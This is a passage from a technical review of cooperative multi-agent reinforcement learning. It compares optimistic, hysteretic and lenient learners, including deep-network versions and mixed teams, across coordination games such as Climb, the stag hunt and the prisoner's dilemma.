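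He also showed how much the weaker methods depend on tuning. In the two-agent Penalty game, ordinary Q-learning with Wei and Luke's settings found a best joint action in almost every run when the penalty was −10. With a penalty of −100, it never did. With Boltzmann choice and a suitable cooling schedule, the same learner succeeded in 99% of runs. Small changes to that schedule can greatly lower the success rate. In Matignon and colleagues' tests of the same game, multiplying the temperature by 0.997 each round gave a 97% success rate, while 0.998 gave 73% and 0.99 gave 62%.

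Tuning a method relies on already knowing the right answer and checking the settings against it, so Palmer looked for a single LMRL2 setting for all four repeated games. The best compromise, θ = 100,000 with the usual cooling rate, reached 100% in the Penalty game and partially stochastic Climb, 99% in ordinary Climb, and 70% in fully stochastic Climb. The 70% is probably a fairer estimate than a tuned score of how LMRL2 would do in a game whose noise is unknown, and it is still higher than SOoN's best tuned result in fully stochastic Climb.

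Palmer's own method, Distributed-Lenient Q-learning, did better still. With synchronized random numbers, it reached the best joint action in at least 99.9% of runs of fully stochastic Climb, including versions with four agents and with penalties a hundred times larger. The synchronized version did worse in Gradient 2, where only 49% of runs ended with a correct policy. A reward of 32 can follow any pair of actions in the last state of the best path, so the agents sometimes settled on a mismatched pair there. They then both switched at the same moment, which produced another mismatch, and kept switching. Without synchronization, 99.6% of runs were correct and 83.7% complete, but each run took 240,000 rounds in a game with 26 state–action pairs.

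### More agents and larger tasks

Wei and Luke tested only pairs of agents. Matignon and colleagues extended the Penalty game to five agents, with a penalty of −100. Without noise, all the methods they tested succeeded in at least 91% of trials. In a noisy version with four agents, the improved FMQ succeeded in 92% of trials, hysteretic learning in 14%, ordinary Q-learning in 6% and Distributed Q-learning in none.

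In Palmer's four-agent games, the improved FMQ needed very long runs. If four agents have settled on the wrong actions and each explores in one round out of ten, they all try action a together about once in 810,000 rounds. Exploring twice as often cuts this to about once in 51,000 rounds, which helps explain why he got his best results with the higher rate in three of the four games, using runs of 150,000 rounds. LMRL2, which explores widely at first, reached 91% in four-agent fully stochastic Climb with the largest penalties, where hysteretic learning managed at most 14%. With two agents and the same settings, LMRL2 reached only 57%. Coordination was no easier with four agents, but the best joint action paid an average of 13 instead of 11, so it was easier to distinguish from action c.

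The evidence for optimism is less clear in larger tasks. In Matignon and colleagues' survey, two predators on a ten-by-ten grid gained 10 for catching a prey and lost 50 for a failed attempt. After 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each, hysteretic agents and WoLF-PHC made about 40 captures per trial, and Distributed Q-learning made about 25. Ordinary Q-learning caught the fewest prey but also received the fewest penalties, with 2,325 over the last 1,000 test trials, compared with 3,333 for hysteretic agents and 6,109 for Distributed Q-learning. These results are averages of only five runs.

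In their largest test, 270 small actuators moved an object across a surface to a goal, with a penalty if it touched either side. After 300 trials, ordinary Q-learners needed about 20 steps to reach the goal, while the best policy takes about three. Hysteretic agents performed similarly but touched the sides more often, and Distributed Q-learning failed. At most 16 actuators affect the object at any moment, so the coordination problem was smaller than it would be if all 270 did. Neither task included a lenient learner, so the evidence on lenient learners that use tables of values comes from games with at most four agents and thirteen states.

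## Do optimism and leniency still work with neural networks?

A table needs an entry for every combination of state and action, so it becomes too large as tasks grow. One task described below, with two agents on a grid, has an estimated 16 million combinations. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which takes a description of the state, often an image, and outputs a value for each action. Optimistic and lenient agents that use these networks can coordinate in far larger tasks than the small games, but the networks introduce new errors, and noisy rewards still mislead the agents.

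### What changes when a network replaces the table

Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) point out in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* that a table treats similar states as distinct. A network generalises, because each update also changes the values of states similar to the one the agent has just visited. The agent therefore needs much less experience, but the table-based rules relied on separate entries. For example, a lenient agent lowers a separate temperature for each action in each state, and a network has no entries to attach those temperatures to.

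Networks also tend to overestimate values. Q-learning values a state by the highest estimate among its actions, and the highest of several inaccurate estimates is usually too high. If four actions are each worth 10 and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, the highest estimate averages 10.875. An ordinary learner corrects such errors when later rewards are lower than estimated, but an optimistic learner gives those rewards little weight. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, measured the effect in Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook together in a small kitchen. The most optimistic hysteretic networks had the highest value estimates and the worst scores.

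Replay memory causes a further problem. A deep Q-network, or DQN, stores its experiences in this memory and trains on random samples from it, which keeps learning stable for a single agent. When several agents learn, the stored experiences go out of date because each agent's partners have since changed. In the object-transport task described below, the memory holds 250,000 steps. Once the agents need only about 37 steps per delivery, replacing its contents takes almost 6,800 deliveries, more than the 5,000 episodes in a whole training run. A much smaller memory would lose the rare early successes. Two agents that act at random choose the same action in only one step out of five, so their first deliveries can take thousands of steps.

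### Hysteretic networks

Omidshafiei, Pazis and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, combined hysteretic learning with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier observations. It suits agents that see only part of their environment. For each stored experience, the agent computes a target

y = r + γ max_b Q(h′, b)

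where h′ is its history of actions and observations after the step, and the values on the right come from an older copy of the network. The agent then adjusts the network towards this target at one of the two hysteretic learning rates, α for good surprises or the smaller β for bad ones.

Their second change was to the replay memory. Amato explains that when agents sample separately from their own memories, they learn from different experiences, which makes learning noisy and unstable. Some early researchers got better results by switching replay off. Omidshafiei and colleagues' agents instead store their experiences by episode and time step. If their memories are the same size and they use the same random seed, they all sample experiences from the same moment without exchanging data. According to *Macro-Action-Based Multi-Agent/Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*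 (2022), this encourages the agents to improve their policies in the same direction.

Amato also describes a later refinement called likelihood Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the whole distribution of an action's returns. An unlikely, bad experience probably means that a partner was exploring, so the agent learns from it more slowly. An unlikely but good one may mean that the agents have found a better joint action, so the agent shouldn't slow its learning. Amato reports that hysteretic networks with this addition outperformed both plain hysteretic networks and forms of lenient Q-learning.

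### Lenient deep Q-networks

Palmer, Bloembergen and colleagues (2018), in *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first tried using leniency to decide which experiences should enter the replay memory. The agents learned poorly, presumably because the memory already held unfiltered experiences from the initial period of random play. In the version that worked, the agent stores every experience together with its leniency at that moment:

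l = 1 − e^(−K·T)

Here T is the temperature for that state and action, and K is a number that the user sets. If the agent later draws an experience that would lower the value, it ignores that experience with probability l. Temperatures start at 1, so with K = 2 the agent initially ignores 86% of such experiences. Each experience keeps its original leniency while it stays in memory. A low reward from the early episodes, when the partner was still acting at random, therefore has little effect even after the agent has become strict.

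An agent that sees noisy images rarely sees exactly the same one twice, so it needs temperatures for groups of similar states. Palmer and Bloembergen used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and reconstruct it. A fixed random projection turns the compressed version into a string of 64 plus and minus signs, and images with the same string share their temperatures.

They also changed the cooling schedule. In LMRL2, later states pass some of their temperature back to earlier ones, but temperatures still fell too quickly in difficult parts of the task. In the new schedule, the agent waits until an episode ends, then cools the last moves most and the first moves least. If it follows the same 33-step path in 300 successful episodes, with the published settings and K = 2, it then accepts 91% of new low results for the last move but only 33% for the first. It can therefore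 learn the true average of the final reward while staying lenient about the moves that lead to it. The agent skips this schedule after a failed episode, so repeated failures at a doorway don't reduce its leniency there.

### Carrying an object together

Palmer and Bloembergen tested the method on a 16-by-16 grid. Two agents leave a room one at a time, grasp an object from its left and right sides, and carry it to a drop zone. The object moves only when both choose the same direction, and they receive no reward until they deliver it. The table shows the average number of steps per episode at the end of training, where the original layout requires at least 33 steps.

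| Learner | Original layout | Layout with narrow passages |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Hysteretic, β/α = 0.5** | 36.4 | 45.3 |
| **Hysteretic, β/α = 0.6** | 36.1 | 704.9 |
| **Hysteretic, β/α = 0.8** | 528.9 | – |
| **Lenient, LMRL2's cooling** | 36.9 | 376.2 |
| **Lenient, new cooling** | 36.8 | 45.7 |

The new cooling schedule made a large difference in the narrow passages. But without noise, a well-chosen hysteretic learner did just as well and needed about 1.6 million training steps, compared with 2.1 million for the lenient learner.

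In the noisy version, the agents choose between two drop zones. The first always pays 0.8. The second pays 1 in 60% of deliveries and 0.4 in the rest, for an average of 0.76. The balance condition for hysteretic values shows why this is hard. A hysteretic learner values the second zone at

(0.6 + 0.16 β/α) / (0.6 + 0.4 β/α)

which is below 0.8 only if β/α is above 0.75. With a ratio of 0.7, the value is 0.81 and the worse zone looks better. But hysteretic agents with ratios above 0.7 often failed to coordinate at all, so once again no fixed ratio does both jobs.

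Hysteretic agents with a ratio of 0.7 settled on the better zone in 42.5% of 40 runs. Palmer and Bloembergen then let the ratio vary within an episode, from as low as 0.4 for early moves to 0.9 for the last, and success rose to 77.5%. Lenient agents with ordinary epsilon-greedy exploration reached 75%, no better than this simpler schedule. Leniency gave an advantage only when the agents also explored according to temperature, choosing a random action with probability T̄^ξ, where T̄ is the average temperature in the current state and ξ is a number set by the user. The best of 27 combinations of settings succeeded in 97.5% of runs. Slower cooling raised this to 100% but took about 1.7 million more steps per run.

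Agents needed to group similar states when Palmer and Bloembergen added noise to the images. Agents with the autoencoder still succeeded in 97.5% of runs, while agents that treated every distinct image as a new state settled on the worse zone. In preliminary trials with prioritized replay, another common way of sampling from memory, lenient agents also consistently chose the worse zone.

A later test in *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2023) was less favourable. It used the same task with four reward schemes and Palmer and Bloembergen's settings. The last three columns show how often each kind of network delivered to the better zone.

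| Better zone | Other zone | Lenient | Hysteretic, varying ratio | Ordinary |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 always | 1 (60%) or 0.4 | 33% | 10% | 21% |
| 0.8 always | 7 (10%) or 0.06 | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| 4 (80%) or 0 | 3 always | 24% | 24% | 17% |
| 32 (10%) or 0 | 3 always | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Leniency was clearly ahead only in the first scheme, the one its inventors had tuned it for. In the last two schemes, optimism should have helped, because the better zone also offers the highest single reward, yet all three networks did badly. Nguyen and colleagues ran only 1,000 episodes and counted even the earliest. After that many episodes, the cap that Palmer and Bloembergen placed on temperatures has fallen only to 37% of its starting value. The low figures therefore reflect slow learning more than where the agents would have ended up. Nguyen and colleagues' own agents, based on a model of human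 memory, learned faster. The best of them scored 80%, 94%, 64% and 29% in the four schemes.

### The lenient learner's dilemma

Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned Climb into a longer task, the Apprentice Firemen Game. Two agents each pick up one piece of equipment, which they cannot exchange, and then meet at a fire. The episode ends when both stand next to it, and the reward depends on the equipment that they brought:

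| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | Explosive | Extinguisher | Blanket |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Explosive** | 0.8 | −1 | 0 |
| **Extinguisher** | −1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **Blanket** | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

If its partner chooses at random, agent 1 gets the highest average reward from the blanket, as it does from action c in Climb. In a partially noisy version, when both agents choose extinguishers, the reward is 1 in 60% of episodes and 0 in the rest. In one layout the agents can watch each other choose, and in another they choose in separate rooms. Palmer and colleagues could also add ten civilians who wander around and block the agents' way.

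Without noise in the rewards, lenient agents and hysteretic agents with a ratio of 0.5 overcame relative overgeneralization, while hysteretic agents with a ratio of 0.9 usually shifted towards choosing the blanket. With noisy rewards, the more optimistic hysteretic agents tended to choose worse equipment. Lenient agents did better, but they struggled in separate rooms when every reward was noisy, and had limited success when civilians were present.

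Until it cools, a lenient agent overrates the extinguisher, as it does action b in the noisy versions of Climb. But a cool agent learns from every penalty of −1, and in a large task with random events, mismatches continue long after the start. The value of picking up equipment depends on the estimated values of many later states, which fluctuate when civilians block the way. In one run that Palmer and colleagues plotted, the extinguisher's value repeatedly rose above the explosive's, which led to long periods of mismatches. If the agents have already cooled, those mismatches lower the explosive's value and push the agents back into relative overgeneralization.

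Palmer and colleagues chose slow cooling, and their agents had still not settled after 10,000 episodes. They confirmed the cause in a simpler version with a single fire. When the agents could reach the fire from fewer cells, fewer temperatures had to fall, and the share of episodes in which both agents brought explosives grew significantly faster.

### Discarding whole episodes

Palmer and colleagues' remedy, negative update intervals, judges an episode by its total reward. For each type of equipment, the agent follows these steps:

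1. It records the highest total reward during an initial period of random play, and sets a minimum equal to it.
2. After each episode, it lowers the minimum a little if the total reward came close to the highest on record.
3. It also tracks the mean and standard deviation of recent totals for that equipment.
4. It stores the episode only if its total reaches both the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation.

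The agent never trains on the episodes it discards. A lenient agent becomes vulnerable to mismatches as it cools, but this filter keeps removing them. The agent also keeps a separate memory of 100 episodes for each type of equipment, so old experiences don't linger when episodes become shorter. Agents with this filter mostly settled on two explosives in both layouts, with and without noise, although a few runs faltered in separate rooms when every reward was noisy.

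The filter works only if the penalties for mismatches are lower than the worst rewards for coordinating. Even then, it can discard low totals caused by chance. Two agents that always brought extinguishers would average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.49, so the published rule would discard every total below 0.11, including all the zeros, and the extinguisher would appear to always earn 1. In the experiments, agents were drawn to the extinguisher at first but later gave it up, so the filter presumably kept enough low totals while mismatches were still common. The agent must also know which episodes to compare. In this task it only has to check which equipment it picked up, but many tasks have no ready-made categories.

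*Deep Maximum Q-Learning* (Dam, 2022) tries to avoid throwing data away. The agent stores a near-maximum of its past targets for each action in each group of similar situations. When a new target is lower, the agent trains on the stored number instead. Because past estimates may have been too high, the agent lowers each stored number after using it. Extra actions quickly make the problem worse in Dam's test game, where two hunters receive r if both try to catch their prey but lose p if only one does. With four actions each and a partner that chooses at random, catching looks worse than the other actions once p exceeds r/2. With six actions, this happens once p exceeds r/4.

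### Optimism without inflated values

Policy-gradient methods avoid part of the trouble because they adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In MAPPO, a widely used method of this kind, a second network called a critic estimates how much reward to expect from each state. The advantage A of an action is the amount by which the result exceeded that expectation. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Zhao and colleagues replace A with

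max(ηA, A)

where η is between 0 and 1. With η = 1 this is ordinary MAPPO. Their main version sets η to 0, so a bad result never directly lowers an action's probability. The critic still learns ordinary averages from recent play, which keeps optimism from inflating the value estimates and avoids an outdated replay memory.

In Climb, with 25 rounds per episode, the optimistic agents earned 11 per round and ordinary MAPPO earned 7. In Penalty games with penalties from −25 to −100, they earned 10 per round and MAPPO earned 2. Two methods designed to improve exploration did no better than MAPPO in these games, because trying more actions doesn't help if the agent then averages in the penalties.

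Zhao and colleagues also tested their method on Overcooked and on simulated robots in which different agents control different joints. It beat strong alternatives on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the rest. The comparison with MAPPO is the most informative because both methods used the same settings and differed only in how they treated negative advantages. On the robot tasks, the optimistic agents learned more slowly at first because they ignored part of their data. One robot with six agents performed better the closer η was to 0, but in an Overcooked kitchen an η of 0.8 worked as well as 0.

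Noisy rewards remain a weakness, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge and leave to future work. Suppose two agents have settled on (b, b) in partially stochastic Climb, where the reward for it is 14 or 0. The critic's estimate is 7, so the advantages are +7 and −7, and in ordinary MAPPO they cancel out. With η = 0, only the +7 affects the update, so the agents keep making b more likely even though its average reward is no higher than the critic's estimate. Zhao and colleagues also prove that the best policy is a fixed point of their method, but this doesn't guarantee that agents will reach it. Zhang and colleagues, who treat optimism as risk-seeking, derive both a policy-gradient rule and a rule closer to Q-learning from the same objective, and the two have the same fixed points.

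### Training together, acting apart

MAPPO's critic sees the full state during training, although each agent later acts alone. Other methods, such as QMIX, use this training phase to learn about joint actions. QMIX combines the agents' individual values into a joint value and requires that raising one agent's value never lowers the joint value. Each agent can then maximise the joint value by choosing the action it values most, provided the others do the same. But QMIX cannot represent Climb under this restriction, because whether action a is better than c depends on the partner's action. It can only approximate the payoffs, and because it gives every joint action the same weight, the penalties can outweigh the single best result.

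In *Weighted QMIX*, Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) change those weights. They give better joint actions a weight of 1 and others a smaller weight α, so the approximation is most accurate where rewards are high. They prove that two such weightings always recover the best joint action if the true joint values are known. They estimate those values with a separate network that doesn't have the restriction, and they trace some of their weaker results to that network's design.

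In *Best Possible Q-Learning*, Jiang and Lu (2023) prove that agents that never see each other's actions can still learn policies that converge to the best joint policy. Each agent updates its own values with a "best possible operator". The guarantee also holds for a simplified version that is more practical to compute. As of September 2026, Amato knows of no multi-agent algorithm guaranteed to reach the global optimum when agents see only part of the state.

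These methods are hard to rank. Zhao and colleagues tested hysteretic networks but no lenient ones, and Palmer's two deep-learning studies included no policy-gradient methods. Maisonhaute and colleagues find comparison difficult across the field because results vary widely between implementations and researchers choose inconsistent baselines. Zhao and colleagues note that optimistic Q-networks usually lose to recent policy-gradient methods on common benchmarks. The evidence for optimism in large tasks is therefore strongest for policy-gradient methods when there is little noise. The evidence that leniency copes better with noise comes mainly from two grid worlds designed or adapted by the group that developed the lenient network.

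### When agents can see or settle each other's choices

Agents that can agree on a joint action have less need to guess which bad results to ignore. In Sheng, Li and colleagues' *Negotiated Reasoning* (2023), the agents stand in a fixed order during training, and each adjusts its intended action based on the intentions of those before it. They repeat this until no agent changes its intended action, and a network then learns to produce the agreed actions in one step. Sheng and colleagues prove that this avoids relative overgeneralization under certain conditions. The agents are not fully independent when they act, because each still needs the random numbers drawn by the agents before it.

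In one test, three agents each choose a number between −10 and 10. The reward function has a broad hill with a maximum of 0 and a narrower peak elsewhere with a maximum of 10. In the other test, two particles must reach a landmark at the same moment.

| Task | Negotiating agents | Lenient network |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Wide peak** | 9.60 | 9.54 |
| **Narrower peak** | 9.64 | 1.63 |
| **Narrowest peak** | 9.71 | −0.07 |
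| **Particles** | 4.76 | −0.75 |

The lenient network matched negotiation only when the peak was easy to find. Sheng and colleagues object that leniency has too many settings to tune, and the settings they list as tuned by automated search include none specific to leniency. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap, though the need for tuning is part of their objection.

Agents can sometimes manage without leniency if one sees the other's choice before making its own. Suppose agent 2 in Climb can see agent 1's action. It can learn a separate reply to each action, so its estimates no longer mix the results of agent 1's different choices. With those replies learned, agent 1 gets 11 for a, 7 for b and 5 for c. Even if agent 2 still picks at random in one round out of ten, the averages are 9.3, 5.7 and 4.7, so an ordinary learner would choose a. Seeing the partner's choice only afterwards is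 less useful, as shown by Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners, which still judged their own actions by averaging over the partner's past behaviour.

Results from the Apprentice Firemen Game partly confirm this. In most settings, agents coordinated better when they could watch each other pick up equipment. Hysteretic agents with ratios of 0.7 and 0.9 settled on two explosives in numerous runs when they could watch each other, but in only two runs when they were in separate rooms. Lenient agents, however, had more successful runs in separate rooms when rewards had little or no noise. Palmer and colleagues also found that some agents had learned to wait and see what their partner chose. When these followers were paired with leaders from other runs that preferred different equipment, only half of them adapted.

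## What happens when a teammate learns by a different rule?

Most tests of optimistic and lenient learners use self-play, in which every agent follows the same rule. In an open network, however, a designer may control only one agent. Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2005), in *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Heterogeneous Cooperative Multi-agent Systems*, reported that one FMQ agent could lead one or more ordinary Q-learners to the best joint action in games where ordinary Q-learners alone failed. They suggested that adding a single "smart" agent could improve a team. In later experiments, this worked in some games, but in others a smart agent and an ordinary one did far worse than two ordinary ones.

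### Four algorithms in every pairing

Sullivan and colleagues tested the claim with ordinary Q-learning, FMQ, LMRL and a lenient evolutionary algorithm. The evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of ten candidate actions and plays five copies of each with the partner. At first it scores a candidate by the best of its five rewards. Later it averages the best two, then the best three, until it averages all five.

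Each pairing played 30 trials of 1,000 runs, with 7,500 rounds per run. The table shows how many runs per 1,000 ended at the best joint action, averaged over the trials.

| Pair | Climb | Partially stochastic Climb | Fully stochastic Climb |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Ordinary + ordinary** | 462.7 | 468.5 | 464.4 |
| **FMQ + FMQ** | 999.9 | 999.8 | 141.5 |
| **LMRL + LMRL** | 991.6 | 998.0 | 928.5 |
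| **Evolutionary + evolutionary** | 837.3 | 303.8 | 197.0 |
| **Ordinary + FMQ** | 999.8 | 998.4 | 3.3 |
| **Ordinary + LMRL** | 468.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| **Ordinary + evolutionary** | 913.5 | 218.5 | 230.9 |
| **FMQ + LMRL** | 999.9 | 998.1 | 4.3 |
| **FMQ + evolutionary** | 910.2 | 419.9 | 108.0 |
| **LMRL + evolutionary** | 913.4 | 214.7 | 235.1 |

The first two columns confirm that an FMQ agent can lead an ordinary learner to the best joint action, but the same pair almost never succeeds in fully stochastic Climb. Two lenient learners reach the best joint action there in 93% of runs and two ordinary learners in 46%, but a lenient learner paired with an ordinary one does so in only 0.3%. In the Penalty game, every pairing succeeds in more than 98% of runs.

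### How the pair gets stuck on the safe action

Sullivan and colleagues plotted one run of partially stochastic Climb in which an ordinary learner and a lenient one ended at (c, c), for a reward of 5. Using the values worked out earlier for a random partner, and taking the ordinary learner as agent 1, the failure goes like this:

1. Both agents start by choosing almost at random. The ordinary agent values a at about −6.3, b at −5.7 and c at 1.7. The lenient agent values a at about 10.5 and b, because of the occasional 14, at almost 13.
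2. The ordinary agent settles first. While an LMRL agent divides its choices among three actions, each with its own temperature, it cools about a third as fast as an agent that cools in every round.
3. Once the ordinary agent plays only c, the lenient agent gets 0 for a, 0 for b and 5 for c. It can no longer get the rewards of 11 and 14 that made a and b look good, and as its leniency fades, its values for them fall.
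4. The lenient agent also settles on c. The ordinary agent could now get 6 by playing b, but its low estimate for b dates from the period of random play, and it has stopped trying b.

Leniency can't prevent this, because if the partner never plays action a, the highest reward for a is still 0, no matter how many rewards the agent collects. The lenient agent's long exploration also makes the ordinary agent's estimates worse. A partner that is still exploring widely plays a in about a third of rounds, much less than the 61% that agent 1 needs before it prefers a.

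This doesn't explain why the mixed pair did as well as two ordinary learners in plain Climb but failed in the partially stochastic version. The two games have the same average rewards, and pairs of ordinary learners did equally well in both, so the lenient agent probably caused the difference. In plain Climb, it starts to favour action a early on, which helps its partner learn a. In the partially stochastic version, it first favours action b, so the ordinary agent often gets −30 when it tries a.

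An FMQ agent succeeds in plain Climb because it commits to action a earlier. Its bonus for an action's best reward widens the gaps between its evaluations. Using the evaluations worked out earlier for a random partner, it plays a in 66% of rounds at a temperature of 9. An ordinary agent 2 then averages 2.4 with a and 1.8 with c, so it starts to prefer a too. A lenient agent that values the three actions at 11, 7 and 5 would play a in only 46% of rounds at the same temperature.

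Committing early is harmful if the agent commits to the wrong action. In fully stochastic Climb, the FMQ heuristic ranks action a last, and a lenient partner can't correct it. In another run that Sullivan and colleagues plotted, the FMQ agent undervalued both a and b early on, and the pair ended with one agent playing b and the other c, for an average reward of 6. Sullivan and colleagues recommended using the same algorithm for every agent where possible, and left open which algorithms suit which partners.

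### LMRL2 with five kinds of partner

Wei and Luke repeated the experiment with LMRL2 in their twelve games. They had tuned each algorithm to each game for self-play, but here they kept the partners at their default settings. The table shows the number of correct policies in 10,000 runs. It omits the Boutilier game and Heaven and Hell, in which every pairing succeeded in at least 9,996 runs.

| Game | LMRL2 | Q-learning | Hysteretic | Distributed | WoLF-PHC | SOoN |
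|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Climb** | 9,999 | 27 | 7 | 9,933 | 0 | 31 |
| **Partially stochastic Climb** | 9,930 | 3 | 6 | 56 | 1 | 26 |
| **Fully stochastic Climb** | 9,016 | 7 | 24 | 2 | 22 | 25 |
| **Penalty** | 9,999 | 8,475 | 8,514 | 10,000 | 9,417 | 9,999 |
| **Common Interest** | 9,971 | 9,888 | 9,867 | 9,997 | 9,977 | 9,889 |
| **Gradient 1** | 10,000 | 1,387 | 1,383 | 8,266 | 85 | 8,601 |
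| **Gradient 2** | 9,997 | 691 | 706 | 1,119 | 376 | 2,186 |
| **RO 1** | 10,000 | 9,625 | 9,617 | 9,998 | 6,931 | 7,786 |
| **RO 2** | 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 14 |
| **RO 3** | 7,332 | 899 | 884 | 2,817 | 530 | 542 |

In Climb, LMRL2 and an ordinary learner succeeded in 0.3% of runs, compared with 17% for two ordinary learners tuned to the game. RO 1 was an exception, with the mixed pair succeeding in 96% of runs and two tuned ordinary learners in 34%. But the mixed pair succeeded only once in RO 2, so relative overgeneralization alone doesn't predict when a lenient agent can make up for an ordinary partner.

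In all twelve games, the results with hysteretic partners are within 40 runs of those with ordinary partners. This is puzzling, because a hysteretic agent with the default settings should rank action a first against a random partner in Climb. Wei and Luke don't comment on the similarity, so the low counts with hysteretic partners are only weak evidence that optimistic partners in general do no better than ordinary ones.

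They also don't say how lenient LMRL2 was in these pairings, which could matter a great deal. Suppose agent 2 is an ordinary learner with the default settings that has settled on c in Climb, and agent 1 keeps playing a. Agent 2 gets 0 for c, so its value for c falls towards 0. It explores in one round out of ten, so it tries a about once in 30 rounds and gets 11 each time. At a learning rate of 0.1, five tries raise its value for a from −6.33 to above 0, so it switches to a after about 150 rounds.

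A lenient agent could therefore win over a partner that keeps exploring, if the lenient agent still valued a highly when its own exploration ended. LMRL2 should still value a highly at that point with the θ of 10⁷ that Wei and Luke tuned for Climb. With the default θ of 1, it would probably have accepted too many low rewards for a by then. The 27 successes suggest that LMRL2 used a θ closer to the default, in which case a more lenient agent might have done better.

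### When a faster partner helps

A Distributed Q-learning agent never lowers its value estimate for an action. Once both agents have played *a* together in Climb and received the reward of 11, it keeps *a* as its policy, and LMRL2 learns to match it. In the noisy versions, it keeps *b* instead because *b* can yield a reward of 14, and LMRL2's best reply is then also *b*.

In two games, Wei and Luke found that LMRL2 did significantly better with a Distributed Q-learning partner than with a copy of itself. In RO 1, complete policies rose from 9,368 to 9,998, while correct policies fell by two. In Common Interest, correct policies rose from 9,971 to 9,997. In that game, the agents must choose different actions in the first state, and both ways of doing so are equally good. Wei and Luke explain that the Distributed Q-learning agent settles much sooner, so LMRL2 then faces an almost fixed environment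 and only has to find its best reply.

The success of this combination is surprising, because two Distributed Q-learning agents solved Common Interest in only 21% of runs. The game's rewards and transition probabilities may explain the difference. In the first state, (b, b) gives a reward of 0.7 and different actions give 0.6, but (b, b) leads to the better second state only 10% of the time, compared with 90% for different actions. A Distributed Q-learning agent values each action as if it always led to the better state. With a discount factor of 0.9, it values b at 9.7 and a at 9.6, so two such agents both wrongly choose b. LMRL2 eventually learns the average values, which are 9.24 for a and 9.05 for b when its partner plays b. It therefore chooses a, and its partner's overestimate does no harm.

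### Where a lenient agent wins its partner over

Bloembergen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2011 after pairing a lenient learner, LFAQ, with the same algorithm without leniency. They tested the pair in two coordination games, in which both agents gain by coordinating but don't always receive equal rewards. In the stag hunt, the lenient agent's stronger tendency to hunt stag made its partner more likely to hunt stag too.

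The lenient replicator equation shows how large this effect can be. The table gives the share of starting points from which both agents end up hunting stag, assuming they learn at the same speed and don't explore.

| κ of the lenient agents | Both ordinary | One lenient | Both lenient |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 26% | 42% | 58% |
| 5 | 26% | 61% | 86% |
| 10 | 26% | 72% | 95% |

One lenient agent always improves on none in this model, whereas adding one to an ordinary pair in Climb can ruin the result.

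The second game was the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but one prefers the opera and the other football. Each gets 1 for meeting at their favourite, ½ for meeting at the other place and 0 for going alone. The lenient agent's favourite had a larger basin of attraction. If the football fan is an ordinary learner, it switches to opera once its partner chooses opera more than two-thirds of the time. A lenient football fan with κ = 5 switches only once that figure passes about 87%, because until then the highest of five rewards for football is still usually 1. The lenient agent's gain comes partly at its partner's expense.

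Several design differences favour the lenient agent here. These games have two actions and no noise. A lone stag hunter gets 0 instead of ⅔, while a mismatch in Climb can bring a penalty of 30. LFAQ also keeps κ constant, so its optimism does not decrease.

Learning speed is probably the most important difference. In the experiments with Climb, the ordinary partner could settle before the lenient one had finished exploring. Bloembergen and colleagues compensated for differences in learning speed. Without that compensation, a lenient agent with κ = 5 would learn at about a fifth of its partner's speed, and the share of starting points that lead to stag in the replicator model would fall from 61% to about 47%. That is still well above 26%, so slower learning reduces the benefit of leniency in the stag hunt but doesn't reverse it.

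An agent that never adapts can also influence a larger group. In *Learning in Networked Interactions*, Bloembergen, Caliskanelli and Tuyls simulated stag hunts between neighbours in networks of 20 to 100 agents. They made the best-connected agents hunt stag 95% of the time whatever happened, which made the others more likely to hunt stag. In networks where a few hubs have most of the connections, a small number of these fixed agents produced most of the effect. The paper leaves networks that mix learning rules to future work.

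### Unfamiliar teammates in recent research

Researchers now mostly use the name ad hoc teamwork for the problem of working with unfamiliar teammates without prior coordination. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which extends the idea to language models that have no agreed protocol, cites several studies of teammates that change their behaviour. But according to *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), the researcher usually controls a single agent, and its teammates follow simple rules or policies that no longer learn. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) likewise tests agents with partners they did not encounter in training.

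*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses "optimistic" in a different sense, for a baseline Q-learning policy trained on the assumption that its partner is fully capable. That assumption doesn't require the agent to give good rewards more weight than bad ones. The most direct evidence on lenient learners with different partners therefore still comes from the small games studied from 2005 to 2016. Tests with fixed teammates can't replace that evidence, because leniency is useful only if the partner's mistakes will become rarer.

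## Can optimism or leniency produce cooperation in a social dilemma?

In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, and leniency only has to help agents reach it. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an agent earns more by defecting whatever its partner does, so ignoring low rewards gives it no reason to cooperate. Q-learning agents sometimes cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but for other reasons, and the cooperation does not always last.

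### Leniency leaves defection ahead

Let R be the reward for mutual cooperation, P the reward for mutual defection, T the reward for defecting against a cooperator, and S the reward for cooperating with a defector. (T is a reward here, not a temperature.) In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. For a lenient agent that keeps the highest of κ rewards, let q be the probability that its partner defects all κ times. The highest reward for defecting is T with probability 1 − q and P with probability q. For cooperating it is R or S, with the same probabilities. Defection's advantage is therefore

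(T − R)(1 − q) + (P − S)q

Both differences are positive and q lies between 0 and 1, so defection stays ahead for every κ.

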